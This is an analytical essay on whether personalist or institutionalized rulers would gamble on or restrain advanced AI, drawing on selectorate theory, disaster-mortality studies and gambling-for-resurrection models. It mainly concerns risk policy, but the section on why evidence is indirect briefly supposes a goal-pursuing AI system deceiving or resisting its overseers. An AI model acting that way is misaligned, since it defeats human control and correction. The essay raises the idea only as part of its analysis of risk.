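# Leader incentives and risk appetite under personalist and institutionalized rule

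## Personalist rule, institutionalized rule and the question about dangerous AI

Political scientists classify governments partly by how much one person can decide alone. Under personalist rule, one person controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no institution can reliably restrain or remove that person. Under institutionalized rule, a party, junta, cabinet, legislature or electorate can restrain and replace the leader under rules that work in practice. Researchers have mostly used the distinction to explain wars, repression and economic growth. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because governments influence how fast developers build more capable systems and how much danger everyone accepts. The gravest danger is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

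One prediction is that an unchecked ruler would gamble on advanced AI, because it promises military and economic advantage, the ruler keeps much of the gain, and nobody at home can punish a bad bet. The competing prediction is that the ruler would hold AI back for fear of losing control. A dictator who has spent decades preventing generals and party colleagues from acting independently has little reason to welcome software that might do so.

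AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems act against the will of the people in charge, who can no longer stop them. A ruler may also fear losing political control, for example to a rival with better AI or to citizens who get uncensored answers from a chatbot. These fears call for different policies. Censoring chatbots does nothing to prevent the first kind of loss, so strict AI rules in a dictatorship are weak evidence of caution about catastrophe.

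### A distinction that cuts across democracy and dictatorship

Dictatorships vary widely in how much they constrain their leaders. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) contrast institutionalized autocracies, such as Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party and Singapore under the People's Action Party, with personalist ones, such as Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko and Iraq under Saddam Hussein. In their data for 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, democracies grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year, institutionalized autocracies by 2.31 percent and personalist autocracies by 1.37 percent. After they adjusted for earlier income trends and lasting differences between countries, institutionalized autocracies still did about as well as democracies, and any growth penalty from autocracy fell on personalist regimes. Growth is very different from risk-taking, but the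 result is a reason to compare rulers by the checks on them as well as by whether they face elections.

Personalism is also distinct from the harshness of a dictatorship. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright used historical data on dozens of features of dictatorships and found that personalism varied independently of the usual scores for democracy and autocracy.

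Nearly all democracies count as institutionalized because voters can remove the leader. Democratic leaders still differ a good deal in how much they control their parties, and a democracy can become more personalized without turning into personalist rule.

### How researchers measure personalism

The political scientist Barbara Geddes first put each regime in a single category using yes-or-no questions, which researchers answer from the judgement of country specialists. The questions include whether access to high office depends on the leader's personal favour, whether the leader personally controls the security forces, and whether specialists regard the politburo, the small committee at the top of a ruling party, as a rubber stamp. A single category hides slow change under one leader. Geddes later worked with Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz to build an index whose score can rise or fall from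 year to year. It has eight items, most of them about the leader's power over the ruling party and the security forces.

Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, added a second dimension, whether the regime is civilian or military, because civilians and officers may see the use of force differently. Together, the two dimensions give four types of dictatorship. Civilian elites can hold the leader to account in a machine, as military officers can in a junta. A boss is an unchecked civilian ruler, and a strongman is an unchecked military ruler. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's profile *Jessica Weeks* gives Saddam Hussein and Mao Zedong as examples of unchecked dictators.

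These questions work badly for democracies, where leaders seldom have private armies. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, therefore looked mainly at the leader's relation to the party. Eight of their ten items concern the leader's career before taking office, such as whether the leader founded the party, how long the leader had belonged to it and which posts the leader had held under its banner. The other two are expert ratings of how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government portrays the leader as extraordinary. Their statistical model treats personalism as a hidden quantity θ and predicts the answer to item j as

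g(δⱼ + βⱼθ),

where δⱼ places the item on the scale, βⱼ measures how sharply it separates more personalist leaders from less personalist ones, and g turns the sum into a probability for the yes-or-no items. Length of party experience (β = 2.52) and founding the party (2.46) separate leaders best. A spell in office as an independent says little (0.54).

Relying on earlier careers guards against circular reasoning. If experts call a leader unchecked partly because that leader has just done something reckless, the measure itself produces some of the correlation between unchecked rule and recklessness. Measures for dictatorships are more prone to this problem because they record what leaders do in office. They also need a cut-off for calling a regime personalist, and Blattman and colleagues concede that most of the underlying scales have no natural one.

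### Preferences, insulation and information

Risk appetite is the chance of disaster a leader accepts for a given gain. It has three parts, and a simple inequality keeps them apart. Let G be the value the leader puts on success and L the value the leader would put on the whole damage if all of it fell on the leader. Let c be the share of that damage that actually reaches the leader, and q the probability of disaster the leader believes in. The leader goes ahead if (1 − q)G is greater than qcL, which is the same as

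q < G / (G + cL).

The leader's preferences fix G and L. Insulation from the costs lowers c. Information determines how close q comes to the true probability.

Suppose a decision could bring a leader either a gain worth 10 or a loss worth 90. A leader who bears the whole loss will accept up to a 10 percent risk of it. If only a third of the loss reaches the leader, the limit rises to 25 percent. If the leader bears the whole loss but advisers report only half the real danger, the leader will unknowingly accept a risk of up to 20 percent. An outside observer would see the last two leaders as reckless and could not easily tell them apart, although better advice would help only the misinformed one.

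There are reasons to expect personalist rule to push all three parts towards more risk. On preferences, Weeks argues that personalist systems tend to select leaders whose personal traits make them more willing to use force. On insulation, Blattman and colleagues cite the theory that unconstrained autocrats suffer less from war and may gain more from it. They also describe the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates who fear the ruler's reprisal censor themselves, depriving him of information he needs to survive. Rulers who promote for loyalty over competence make this worse.

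The insulation argument is much weaker for the worst AI outcomes. A disaster that kills everyone would also kill the ruler, so c cannot fall far. Insulation matters more for lesser disasters, such as an AI failure that ruins one region or industry. Bad information can mislead a ruler about either kind of disaster.

### Where the main AI powers stand

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI systems, so those two governments matter most. Among the smaller AI powers, Britain is near the institutionalized end because a majority in the House of Commons can bring down the government and a governing party can replace its prime minister. Russia is near the personalist end. Vladimir Putin ran for president in 2018 as an independent and has a National Guard that answers to him.

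The United Arab Emirates, a large investor in AI, is harder to classify. Dolan, in *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'*, groups it with Singapore as an "institutional autocracy" with high state capacity. Dolan judges states by their compliance with rules of good government, and a state can run its ministries by rule even if almost nobody can dismiss the ruler. The rulers of the seven emirates formally elect the president from among themselves, but no party or elected legislature can remove him.

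China is the disputed case. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, gave the standard statement of the view that Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader since 2012, has returned the country to personalistic rule after decades of collective leadership. By then Xi had declined to groom a successor, the legislature had abolished the president's two-term limit, and the military commission he heads had taken sole charge of the paramilitary police. Wen, in *The Personalist Republic of China*, describes institutions that now gather power and pass it downward without constraining anyone at the top.

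Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright disagreed in 2018. Using the eight-item index in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*, they judged Xi close to but below the personalist threshold. Xi largely controlled top appointments, but he had risen through an established party that still promoted people partly for competence, and he had no armed force loyal to him alone.

Later events have weakened that answer. Wu's *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping* reports that between October 2022 and April 2026 the party punished or investigated 47 members and alternates of the Central Committee, the body that formally elects the top leaders. That was 12.5 percent of the total, compared with 5.32 and 0.8 percent over the same stretch of the two previous committees. Five of the seven members of the Central Military Commission have also fallen. Many of the purged officials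 were widely regarded as Xi's own men, and Wu attributes the purges to rivalry among followers who compete with each other but do not challenge Xi. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (October 2026) reported that Xi was preparing for a fourth term with no successor.

Sceptics can read such upheaval as a sign of weakness. Jamestown's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* recounts that observers already disagreed sharply about Xi's hold on power when the Politburo reviewed new rules for the party's coordinating bodies in June 2025. Wu agrees that Xi may not feel secure. However, a ruler can fear plots even if there is no working procedure for removing him.

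Another objection is that China was less institutionalized before Xi than the comparison assumes. Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, argues that China's institutions have been weak under every leader since 1978 and that informal balances mattered much more. Czin (2025), in *Burying Deng*, calls the earlier institutionalization something of a façade. These points make China before 2012 a weaker example of institutionalized rule, and so make the comparison of the country before and after Xi less clear, but they don't make Xi less personalist. China now fits the definition of personalist rule on appointments and the security forces. Nobody knows whether any official body could remove Xi, and that will probably remain true until somebody tries.

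The more modest claim about the United States is that power there is becoming personalized under Donald Trump, president from 2017 to 2021 and again since 2025. Frantz and colleagues name the country under Trump as an example of what observers feared. Liberal Currents' *America's Paths to Personalism* attributes the problem to the presidency itself. It argues that a president governs by giving orders and, unlike a prime minister, cannot be removed by a simple majority in one chamber, and that impeachment has proven too high a bar.

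Defenders of strong presidential control reply that the Constitution vests executive power in one elected person, so a president who commands the agencies makes officials answerable to voters. They can add that courts still block presidential orders and that the Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president a third time. The index can't settle this dispute, because it stops at 2020 and leaves out how a leader treats the legislature and the courts. A high score would suggest only that a party is unlikely to restrain its leader, not that nobody can. The United States therefore still belongs on the institutionalized side. But its checks often work slowly, and a court ruling that came months after an irreversible decision about AI would be too late to restrain anyone.

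### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI catastrophe has happened, and nobody has observed how a personalist and an institutionalized government would each respond to the same dangerous system. There are only two leading AI powers, so a statistical comparison of AI policy by regime type would mean little. Researchers have to reason from wars, nuclear programmes, past decisions, public statements and formal models, but AI differs from war and nuclear weapons in ways that could make the analogy invalid.

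Private firms build AI, so a ruler's risk appetite affects it through regulation, state purchases and pressure on companies. Leaders decide on wars and states built the first nuclear weapons, so a ruler's risk appetite affected those decisions more or less directly. With AI, an institutionalized government could run a large risk that no leader chose, because firms compete and the legislature has not acted.

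Each new generation of AI brings revenue and useful military tools, while the gravest harm may come years later, from systems more capable than any now in use. A failed invasion, by contrast, starts to hurt the attacker within weeks. The longer delay with AI makes the gamble more attractive to any leader who expects to be out of power before the harm comes, including elected leaders with fixed terms.

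Finally, an AI system might itself act against the ruler. Unlike a warhead, an AI system that pursues goals could deceive or resist the people in charge, much as an ambitious general might. Statistics on nuclear weapons include no such case, and the closest evidence is how rulers treat armies they distrust. Even that evidence supports the prediction of restraint only if the ruler believes that losing control of AI is possible. A ruler who expects AI to obey perfectly would want more of it, to replace disloyal officers.

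## Selectorate theory: do rulers with few backers neglect catastrophic risk?

How far a ruler can ignore other people's losses depends partly on how many of those people the ruler needs. Selectorate theory, as set out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), models this formally using the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is a large part of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the winning coalition a few dozen officials and generals.

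The theory's main prediction is that leaders with small coalitions spend little on things that benefit everybody. Protection from catastrophe benefits everybody, so rulers with few backers seem likely to neglect it.

### How the model works

In each round the leader divides a budget R three ways. Some of it buys public goods, such as national security or the rule of law, which reach the whole population. Some buys private goods, such as monopolies and kickbacks, which only coalition members receive. The leader keeps the rest.

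In one illustration of the choice between public and private goods in selectorate theory, a leader has a budget of $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs only 10 backers, each can be offered $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. With 100 backers, the offer falls to $10 each, so they will prefer the public good.

A challenger then tries to break up the coalition by promising to spend the whole budget on a new one, which would include the current supporter least attached to the leader. But nobody can hold the challenger to promises about later rounds. Once in office, he will rebuild the coalition around the people he likes best, and nobody knows beforehand who they are. A supporter who defects therefore has only a W/S chance of a lasting place, which is one in a hundred for a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 1,000. Supporters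 who stay loyal are certain to keep their places.

The leader can exploit this by spending only m, the amount that leaves the wavering supporter indifferent:

v(m) = (1 − δ)v(R) + δ[(W/S)v(m) + (1 − W/S)u(m)].

Here v is the value a coalition member gets from a given budget, and u is the value an outsider gets from its public goods alone. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about later rounds. The left side is the value of staying. The right side is one round of the challenger's full generosity, followed by the gamble on being kept. (The equation ignores personal liking for the leader, which the authors assume to be very small.)

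The effect is easiest to see if all spending is private and supporters value it in proportion to its size. The equation then gives m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S). With δ at 0.9, a leader has to spend about 10 percent of the budget to stay in office if W/S is 0.01, and about 18 percent if it is 0.5. So leaders prefer small coalitions and large selectorates, which in practice means autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. These results hold while W is no more than about half of S. Beyond that point, a leader only has to stop the challenger from assembling a coalition, and the effects of W and S reverse. The authors think such systems are rare.

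Coalition size and personalism are different things. A boss and the leader of a machine might each depend on 20 people, but in the machine those 20 can meet, agree and remove the leader. Weeks objects to selectorate theory's assumption that coalition members lose their privileges when the ruler falls, because elites in many dictatorships have their own power and owe their rank to seniority or competence. If Weeks is right, the argument about loyalty fits personalist rule, where posts depend on the ruler's favour, better than institutionalized dictatorship.

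### Harms that insiders can and cannot escape

A toy example shows how coalition size could affect spending on safety. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out the challenger. A leader with a budget R of 100 spends s on safety and shares the rest equally among the coalition. Safety is worth 0.2√s to every person in the country, so a supporter receives

(R − s)/W + 0.2√s.

Each additional unit spent on safety reduces each supporter's rewards by 1/W and adds 0.1/√s in protection. These are equal when √s = 0.1W, so the supporters' best choice is s = (0.1W)². A coalition of 10 wants to spend 1 unit of the budget on safety and a coalition of 50 wants to spend 25, so the theory predicts that smaller coalitions will neglect safety.

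But in this version the supporters keep their private rewards however little the leader spends on safety. That may be realistic for a flood in a distant province, or for an AI failure that ruins an industry in which no insider has money. It is wrong for a catastrophe that would take the insiders' wealth too. Let such a catastrophe happen with probability q(s), and drop the separate safety benefit to keep things simple. A supporter now wants the largest possible value of

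(1 − q(s))(R − s)/W.

Coalition size, W, divides the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which level of safety spending, s, is best. Suppose the risk is 40 percent with no safety spending and falls by one percentage point for each unit spent. The best choice is then 20 units whether the coalition has 10 members or 50, and this raises a supporter's expected reward from 60/W to 64/W.

W drops out only if supporters have nothing to lose but their private rewards. If each would also lose something worth B, such as their life, the best choice becomes 20 + WB/2, up to the 40 units that eliminate the risk. With B at 0.2, the small coalition chooses 21 and the large one 25. With B at 0.8, they choose 24 and 40, so a sizeable gap can reappear. Once B reaches 4, both choose 40, even though a member of the small coalition then values life at less than half of an undiminished reward. Larger coalitions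 never choose less safety in this example, but the small coalition no longer comes close to ignoring the danger.

The predicted neglect therefore applies to harms that insiders can escape, and it weakens for harms that would destroy them along with the ruler, such as human extinction and probably a lasting loss of control over AI. An engineered pandemic is harder to classify, because a ruler's circle might count on bunkers and early vaccines. In every case the prediction depends on what the insiders believe, so a coalition that wrongly expects to escape will behave as in the first version of the example.

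The best direct evidence for this distinction is a study of sea-level monitoring stations. Quiroz Flores (2018), in *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, counted each country's stations as a minimum measure of its protection against ocean hazards. Leaders with large coalitions installed more of them. But where the national capital was close to the sea, and the ruling coalition was itself exposed, leaders under all political systems installed more. The comparison is between countries, so something else about coastal capitals might explain part of the result. The finding also may not apply to slowing down AI, which could be very expensive and would be meant to prevent a disaster of a kind nobody has yet seen, whereas monitoring stations are cheap and protect against a familiar danger.

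The theory is also hard to apply to AI. In the theory, national security is a standard public good, and public goods help produce economic growth. A leader with a large coalition therefore has reasons both to pursue powerful AI and to make it safe. The theory does not determine which reason is stronger, because that depends on how supporters weigh prosperity and military strength against a small chance of catastrophe.

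### Deaths in natural disasters

Governments can't prevent earthquakes, but their preparation and relief affect how many people die. *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2013) uses this effect to test the theory, combining an international database of disasters with records of protests and leaders' time in office. Its scores for W run from 0 (mostly military regimes) to 1 (which includes Western European democracies).

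Across 5,157 country-years, disasters killed fewer people where rulers depended on large coalitions. Higher income was associated with fewer deaths in large-coalition systems but had no clear association with deaths in small-coalition ones, as one would expect if rulers with few backers keep extra revenue for those backers. The pattern faded when each country was compared only with itself over time, which the paper attributes to how seldom a country's institutions change.

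They then followed 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004 and estimated the hazard, the rate at which leaders still in office at a given moment lose it. If nobody died, five disasters in a year raised an autocrat's hazard by about 20 percent and lowered a democrat's by about 7 percent. Adding 10,000 deaths nearly doubled the democrat's hazard and hardly changed the autocrat's.

Their explanation is that disasters threaten autocrats and democrats in different ways. An autocrat's supporters care little about deaths among the public, but a disaster crowds angry people into camps, where they can organize. In the most autocratic systems, each additional disaster was associated with about 2 percent more protest. Voters in a democracy take a high death toll as a sign that their leader is incompetent, though they do not blame the leader for the earthquake itself.

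The contrast is less certain than it appears from these figures. Only about 0.2 percent of democratic cases have a toll of 10,000, so the near-doubling depends heavily on what happened after smaller disasters. Deaths have a statistically significant effect on democratic leaders when they are considered separately. However, the estimated difference in this effect between democratic and autocratic leaders is 0.064 with a standard error of 0.050, which could easily be due to chance.

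The cases that Quiroz Flores and Smith describe concern small coalitions rather than personalist rule. When Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the military junta made no effort to evacuate people, and within a week soldiers were forcing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. China, which still had a collective leadership, mounted a serious relief operation after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, a powerful province where the government feared protest, but gave only half-hearted help to remote Qinghai after an earthquake in 2010. Quiroz Flores and Smith's statistics also concern coalition size rather than personalist rule. They considered Geddes's categories of dictatorship but set them aside because the categories do not correspond to coalition size.

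The findings suggest that an autocrat would worry about an AI accident that brought crowds onto the streets, but might respond by keeping crowds from gathering rather than by preventing accidents. Low-casualty disasters seem to help democratic leaders, perhaps because handing out relief makes them look competent. A leader who is rewarded for relief has less reason to fund prevention, even though the worst AI outcomes would leave no survivors to help.

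### Whether coalition size or democracy explains the results

When Quiroz Flores and Smith replaced W with an ordinary democracy score, they got similar results. This makes it hard to tell whether the results reflect the number of backers or a free press, competitive elections or something else that comes with democracy.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found the same difficulty in the theory's main tests, published in a 2003 book. Scores for W and for democracy have a correlation of 0.8. The tests were meant to show that W mattered even after controlling for democracy. But instead of the full democracy score, the regressions included only the residual, the part of each country's score that W and S did not predict.

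This procedure attributes everything that W and democracy have in common to W. Suppose democracy rises by γ for each unit of W, and the outcome rises by β for each unit of democracy. The procedure then adds γβ to the estimated effect of W, the same error that would result from leaving democracy out.

Clarke and Stone reran the regressions with the real control variables. The estimated effect of coalition size (W) on government spending changed from 2.32 to −4.47, which means larger coalitions were associated with less spending, contrary to the theory. The book had credited the largest coalitions with almost 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate. Of 70 estimates, 28 lost statistical significance, 5 became significant in the opposite direction, and 64 had exaggerated the effect of W under the original method.

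Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the statistical point but rejecting the conclusion. They ran new tests without the faulty procedure, controlling for the elements of democracy that W does not include. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more than those other elements for 25 of the 31.

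The old measure of W was crude, with only five possible values. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a new one from the indicators of V-Dem, a research project that collects expert ratings of political institutions. They compared it with eight widely used indicators of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. The new measure generally fitted the data better, including among nondemocracies alone. The result for nondemocracies is the most relevant to personalist rule because it does not depend on the contrast between dictatorships and democracies. However, a better fit cannot establish that coalition size causes the policies, and results for ordinary public goods may not carry over to rare catastrophes.

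A different criticism is that S and W may not mean much in a dictatorship. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, point out that many authoritarian systems lack formal institutions governing a change of leader, or have ones that make no difference. They also argue that the measures of both groups are flawed and that the theory's assumptions are more restrictive than those of earlier work on selectorates. They call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. The problem is worst under personalist rule, because researchers can't count the people whose support keeps a ruler in place if nobody knows how that ruler could be removed.

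Some governments with small coalitions have also provided a great deal to the public. South Korea and Taiwan expanded schooling and industrialized under authoritarian rule, and *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012) examines such East Asian "developmental states" as a case for the theory. The Soviet Union provided free health care and higher education. Ideology, foreign threats or fear of revolt can apparently lead a ruler to provide public goods that the immediate supporters would not have demanded. The growth figures of Blattman and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the theory, since institutionalized autocracies grew as fast as democracies while their rulers usually depended on far fewer people.

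Selectorate theory plausibly explains why a ruler with few backers would tolerate harm to outsiders, and the disaster data fit it loosely. It is much weaker at explaining how personalist and institutionalized dictatorships differ, which is the comparison that matters most for China.

### Published risk assessments and the short-termism of voters

Another argument for democracy is that democratic governments seem more likely to publish their risk assessments, which allows outsiders to notice what officials have missed. Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada have public national risk assessments that cover at least some global hazards. Comparable documents from non-democratic governments are hard to find. New Zealand used to keep its assessment secret and faced harsh criticism when it released the document. Researchers who examined the country's plans for global catastrophes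 found them lacking and suggested improvements.

This is weak evidence about risk appetite, since a dictatorship may keep thorough assessments secret and a democracy may publish a warning and then do nothing. The argument is better as a point about information. If critics can read the plan, a leader is more likely to hear of a danger that officials have overlooked.

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk. They mean the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ends humanity's capacity for justice and a good life. Most such risks are remote, individually unlikely and hard to understand. A single voter gains almost nothing by studying them, so most voters remain ignorant, and many hold political beliefs to belong to a group. Politicians who want re-election prefer benefits that voters will see soon, and leave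 the harms to later generations, who cannot vote them out.

Defenders of democracy can answer that some of this comes from the way elections work rather than from the public's priorities. Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of people studies an issue at length, have generally recommended much stricter climate policies than European governments were pursuing. Porter and Gibbons also claim less than their title might suggest. They allow that today's democracies may outperform today's non-democracies, though they doubt that democratic institutions are the main reason. They say that nobody knows which system would be best, and they argue for experimenting with alternatives, some of which do not exist yet, rather than for adopting personalist rule.

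Their point about ignorance shows that selectorate theory assumes supporters recognize the danger. A large coalition makes a leader provide what supporters value, and supporters cannot value protection from a danger they have never heard of or don't believe in. In the toy example, if supporters see no benefit in safety, the best s is zero for a coalition of any size. A handful of insiders is easier to brief than an electorate of a hundred million. That could give a dictator's circle an advantage on a technical subject such as AI, but only if its experts dare to report bad news.

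## Models of rulers who gamble to stay in office

A leader who expects to lose power may choose a risky policy because only an unlikely success would keep him in office. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. A leader can do this without enjoying risk or misjudging the odds. Most of the theory is about decisions to start or end wars, and its best-known early version was about leaders who answer to a public.

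Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat the leader as the public's agent, who knows far more than the public about how an intervention abroad is likely to go. Citizens cannot see whether the leader had good reasons to fight, so they judge by results and remove leaders who lose. The threat of removal discourages leaders from fighting needless wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing a reason to fight on, because he would lose office anyway if he accepted peace on bad terms. The war can then continue after a fully informed public would have ended it.

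### Why leaders in trouble prefer risk

In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) show that the same behaviour can arise when no one is hiding information. In their model, a leader cares only about staying in office and needs the support of half the selectorate. Each member becomes steadily more likely to support the leader as the conflict's outcome improves, but the leader's chance of survival rises in an S-shaped curve.

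Suppose a leader needs the support of more than half of a 200-member selectorate whose members decide independently. If each member supports the leader with a probability of 35 percent, the leader has almost no chance of survival. The chance is about 8 percent when that probability is 45 percent and about 92 percent when it is 55 percent, and survival is nearly certain at 65 percent. For a leader at 45 percent, a coin toss that moves support to either 35 or 55 percent leaves average support unchanged but raises the chance of survival from 8 to about 46 percent. For a leader at 55 percent, a coin toss between 45 and 65 percent lowers it from 92 to about 54 percent. The same leader should therefore gamble when likely to lose office, but not when likely to keep it.

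Goemans and Fey leave differences between democracy and autocracy to later work, but they suggest that a larger selectorate would make both tendencies more extreme. The figures are consistent with this, since with 20 members instead of 200, the first coin toss raises the leader's chances only from about 33 to about 38 percent. On this reasoning, a failing democratic leader has more to gain from a gamble than a failing dictator. But the result depends heavily on members deciding independently. Real voters react to the same news, which flattens the curve for a large electorate.

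In the model, the stronger side sometimes offers its desperate opponent better terms to prevent a gamble. But if the outcome matters more to the weaker side's supporters, keeping the weaker leader in office would take larger concessions than the stronger leader is willing to make, so the stronger leader lets the opponent gamble.

Goemans and Fey's example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. German leaders expected to lose a long war. They had refused political reform at home, so they believed that only the spoils of victory could reward the working class and prevent a revolution. Unrestricted submarine warfare might force Britain to negotiate, but it would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed it as a "Vabanque-spiel", an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen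 if the admirals were wrong, they asked where Germany would stand by autumn if it didn't use the submarines. British leaders knew of the submarine threat and still offered terms they knew Germany would reject. They expected to win, and they could satisfy their working class by extending the vote.

The case fits the theory well, but Goemans and Fey chose it for that fit and say that it cannot replace a statistical test. Overconfidence may also explain part of the decision, since the navy promised to make Britain negotiate before American forces could matter. Germany was not under personalist rule either, since the Kaiser decided in council with generals and ministers, and the chancellor gave up his opposition partly because the generals had turned against him. A group of leaders has little reason to restrain any one member if they all expect to fall together.

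### What happens to leaders who lose office

In Goemans and Fey's model, losing office is equally bad however it happens. But Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, distinguishes ill health, regular procedures and irregular removal such as a coup, and argues that how leaders leave affects what happens to them afterwards. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years after the Cuban missile crisis and he retired on a pension, but other deposed rulers have been imprisoned or shot.

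Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, uses such differences to explain who continues a losing war. Democratic leaders want to withdraw quickly to appease the public, and dictators want to withdraw before their enemies at home overthrow them. Leaders of mixed regimes, where several groups compete for power but exclude much of the population, gamble by fighting on. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, argues that only these leaders are likely to face exile, prison or death as well as loss of office whether they lose moderately or disastrously. They hold out for a victory because accepting a moderate defeat would not protect them.

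In Goemans's account, a leader's decision to gamble depends on whether failure would make their fate any worse. A personalist ruler who can survive a moderate defeat should therefore accept it, which differs from the common prediction that dictators gamble. Goemans's mixed regimes don't correspond to either personalist or institutionalized rule.

In this example with invented numbers, staying in office is worth 100 to every leader, and a gamble succeeds with probability 0.3. If it fails, the leader loses office. A personalist ruler expects a payoff of −100 however he leaves office. An institutionalized leader expects 40 from retiring without gambling, or −20 after a failed gamble. The last row adds a personalist ruler whom a foreign government has promised safe exile, worth 0, if he leaves without gambling.

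| Leader | Chance of survival without gambling | Value of not gambling | Value of gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist, insecure | 0.10 | −80 | −40 | Gamble |
| Institutionalized, insecure | 0.10 | 46 | 16 | Refrain |
| Personalist, secure | 0.95 | 90 | −40 | Refrain |
| Personalist, insecure, with an offer of exile | 0.10 | 10 | −40 | Refrain |

The dangerous combination is insecurity with a punishment that the ruler can't avoid by being careful. Let r be the chance of surviving without gambling and p the chance that the gamble succeeds. Let O be the value of office, X the value of an ordinary exit and F the value of an exit after a failed gamble. The leader gambles if

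(p − r)(O − X) > (1 − p)(X − F).

The left side is the improvement in the chance of survival, multiplied by how much more office is worth than leaving. The right side is the chance of failure, multiplied by how much worse failure makes the exit. For the insecure personalist ruler, X and F are both −100, so the right side is zero and any improvement in the odds justifies the gamble. The result would be the same if both exits were worth −10 or −1,000.

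The inequality can also favor gambling for an institutionalized leader. The insecure institutionalized leader in the table would gamble if an ordinary exit were worth less than about 7 instead of 40, for instance because it would lead to prosecution. Safe retirement for former leaders therefore removes one motive for recklessness.

Studies of real leaders have not settled whether insecurity in office makes conflict more likely, and Chiozza and Goemans's *Peace Through Insecurity* links it with less conflict.

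### Rulers who can survive a failure

The secure personalist ruler in the table refrains from gambling because failure would remove him from office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, argue that a failed gamble often wouldn't remove an entrenched autocrat. They cite Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait after ten years in power, suffered a crushing defeat and stayed in office because his core supporters remained loyal.

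The model extends selectorate theory, in which supporters stay loyal because they may not keep their places under a new ruler. A ruler who has just taken power does not yet know which supporters to trust, so they can't count on keeping their places under him either. Over time he learns which supporters he dislikes and replaces them. Those who remain grow confident that their private rewards will continue, so they become reluctant to abandon him even after a disaster. In a democracy, private rewards are a small part of what supporters receive, so long tenure adds much less to their loyalty.

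The model treats a leader's general performance as a bell-shaped random quantity. A dispute with another state adds a second random quantity, which widens the spread of possible results. Supporters remove the leader if the total falls below a threshold. Suppose the two quantities have equal spread, a dispute brings neither gain nor loss on average, and fighting it costs nothing. (The full model lets leaders spend money to improve the outcome.) The unit for the leader's expected distance from the threshold is one standard deviation of general performance.

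A leader 1.5 units below the threshold can gamble for resurrection by entering a dispute, which raises the chance of survival from 7 to 14 percent. For a leader 1 unit above it, a dispute lowers the chance from 84 to 76 percent, which is a good reason to avoid the risk. For a leader 3 units above it, the chance falls only from 99.9 to 98.3 percent, and a modest private benefit from the dispute, such as glory or revenge, could outweigh that loss.

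In this model, leaders are most cautious at middling levels of security, when they are doing fairly well but could still lose office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith place democratic leaders and new autocrats in that position most of the time. Records of militarized disputes for 178 countries between 1840 and 2014 fit their prediction that autocrats start more disputes the longer they rule.

If the secure personalist ruler in the earlier table would survive a failed gamble nine times out of ten, gambling would be worth 86 to him instead of −40, only 4 less than refraining. He would gamble if success also brought him something he valued at 20, such as a place in history.

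The model classifies rulers by coalition size, but it suits personalist rule because it requires a ruler who can dismiss supporters at will. It fits China less well. Under the model, replacements should become rarer as a ruler learns whom to trust, but the purges Wu counted have been heavier since 2022 than in either of Xi's earlier terms. Either Xi is still learning whom to trust, or his followers' loyalty has other sources.

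### How far ahead a ruler looks

A secure ruler may also have more reason to care about long-term harm. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1993 by comparing rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while a stationary bandit, who controls one territory for years, takes only a regular share and protects people from other thieves so he can collect from them again. Olson concluded that an autocrat who expects to rule for a long time has a selfish interest in the country's future, but one who expects to fall soon will seize whatever he can.

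A ruler who cares about harm only while in office will give less weight to distant dangers when the yearly risk of removal is higher. If that risk is 5 percent, the chance of still being in office in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the ruler will give a danger ten years away about 60 percent of its full weight. If the risk is 15 percent, the ruler will give it about 20 percent.

An AI programme might bring a leader gains worth 10 almost at once and an expected loss of 25 in ten years. The more secure ruler discounts that loss to 15 and holds back, while the less secure one discounts it to 5 and goes ahead.

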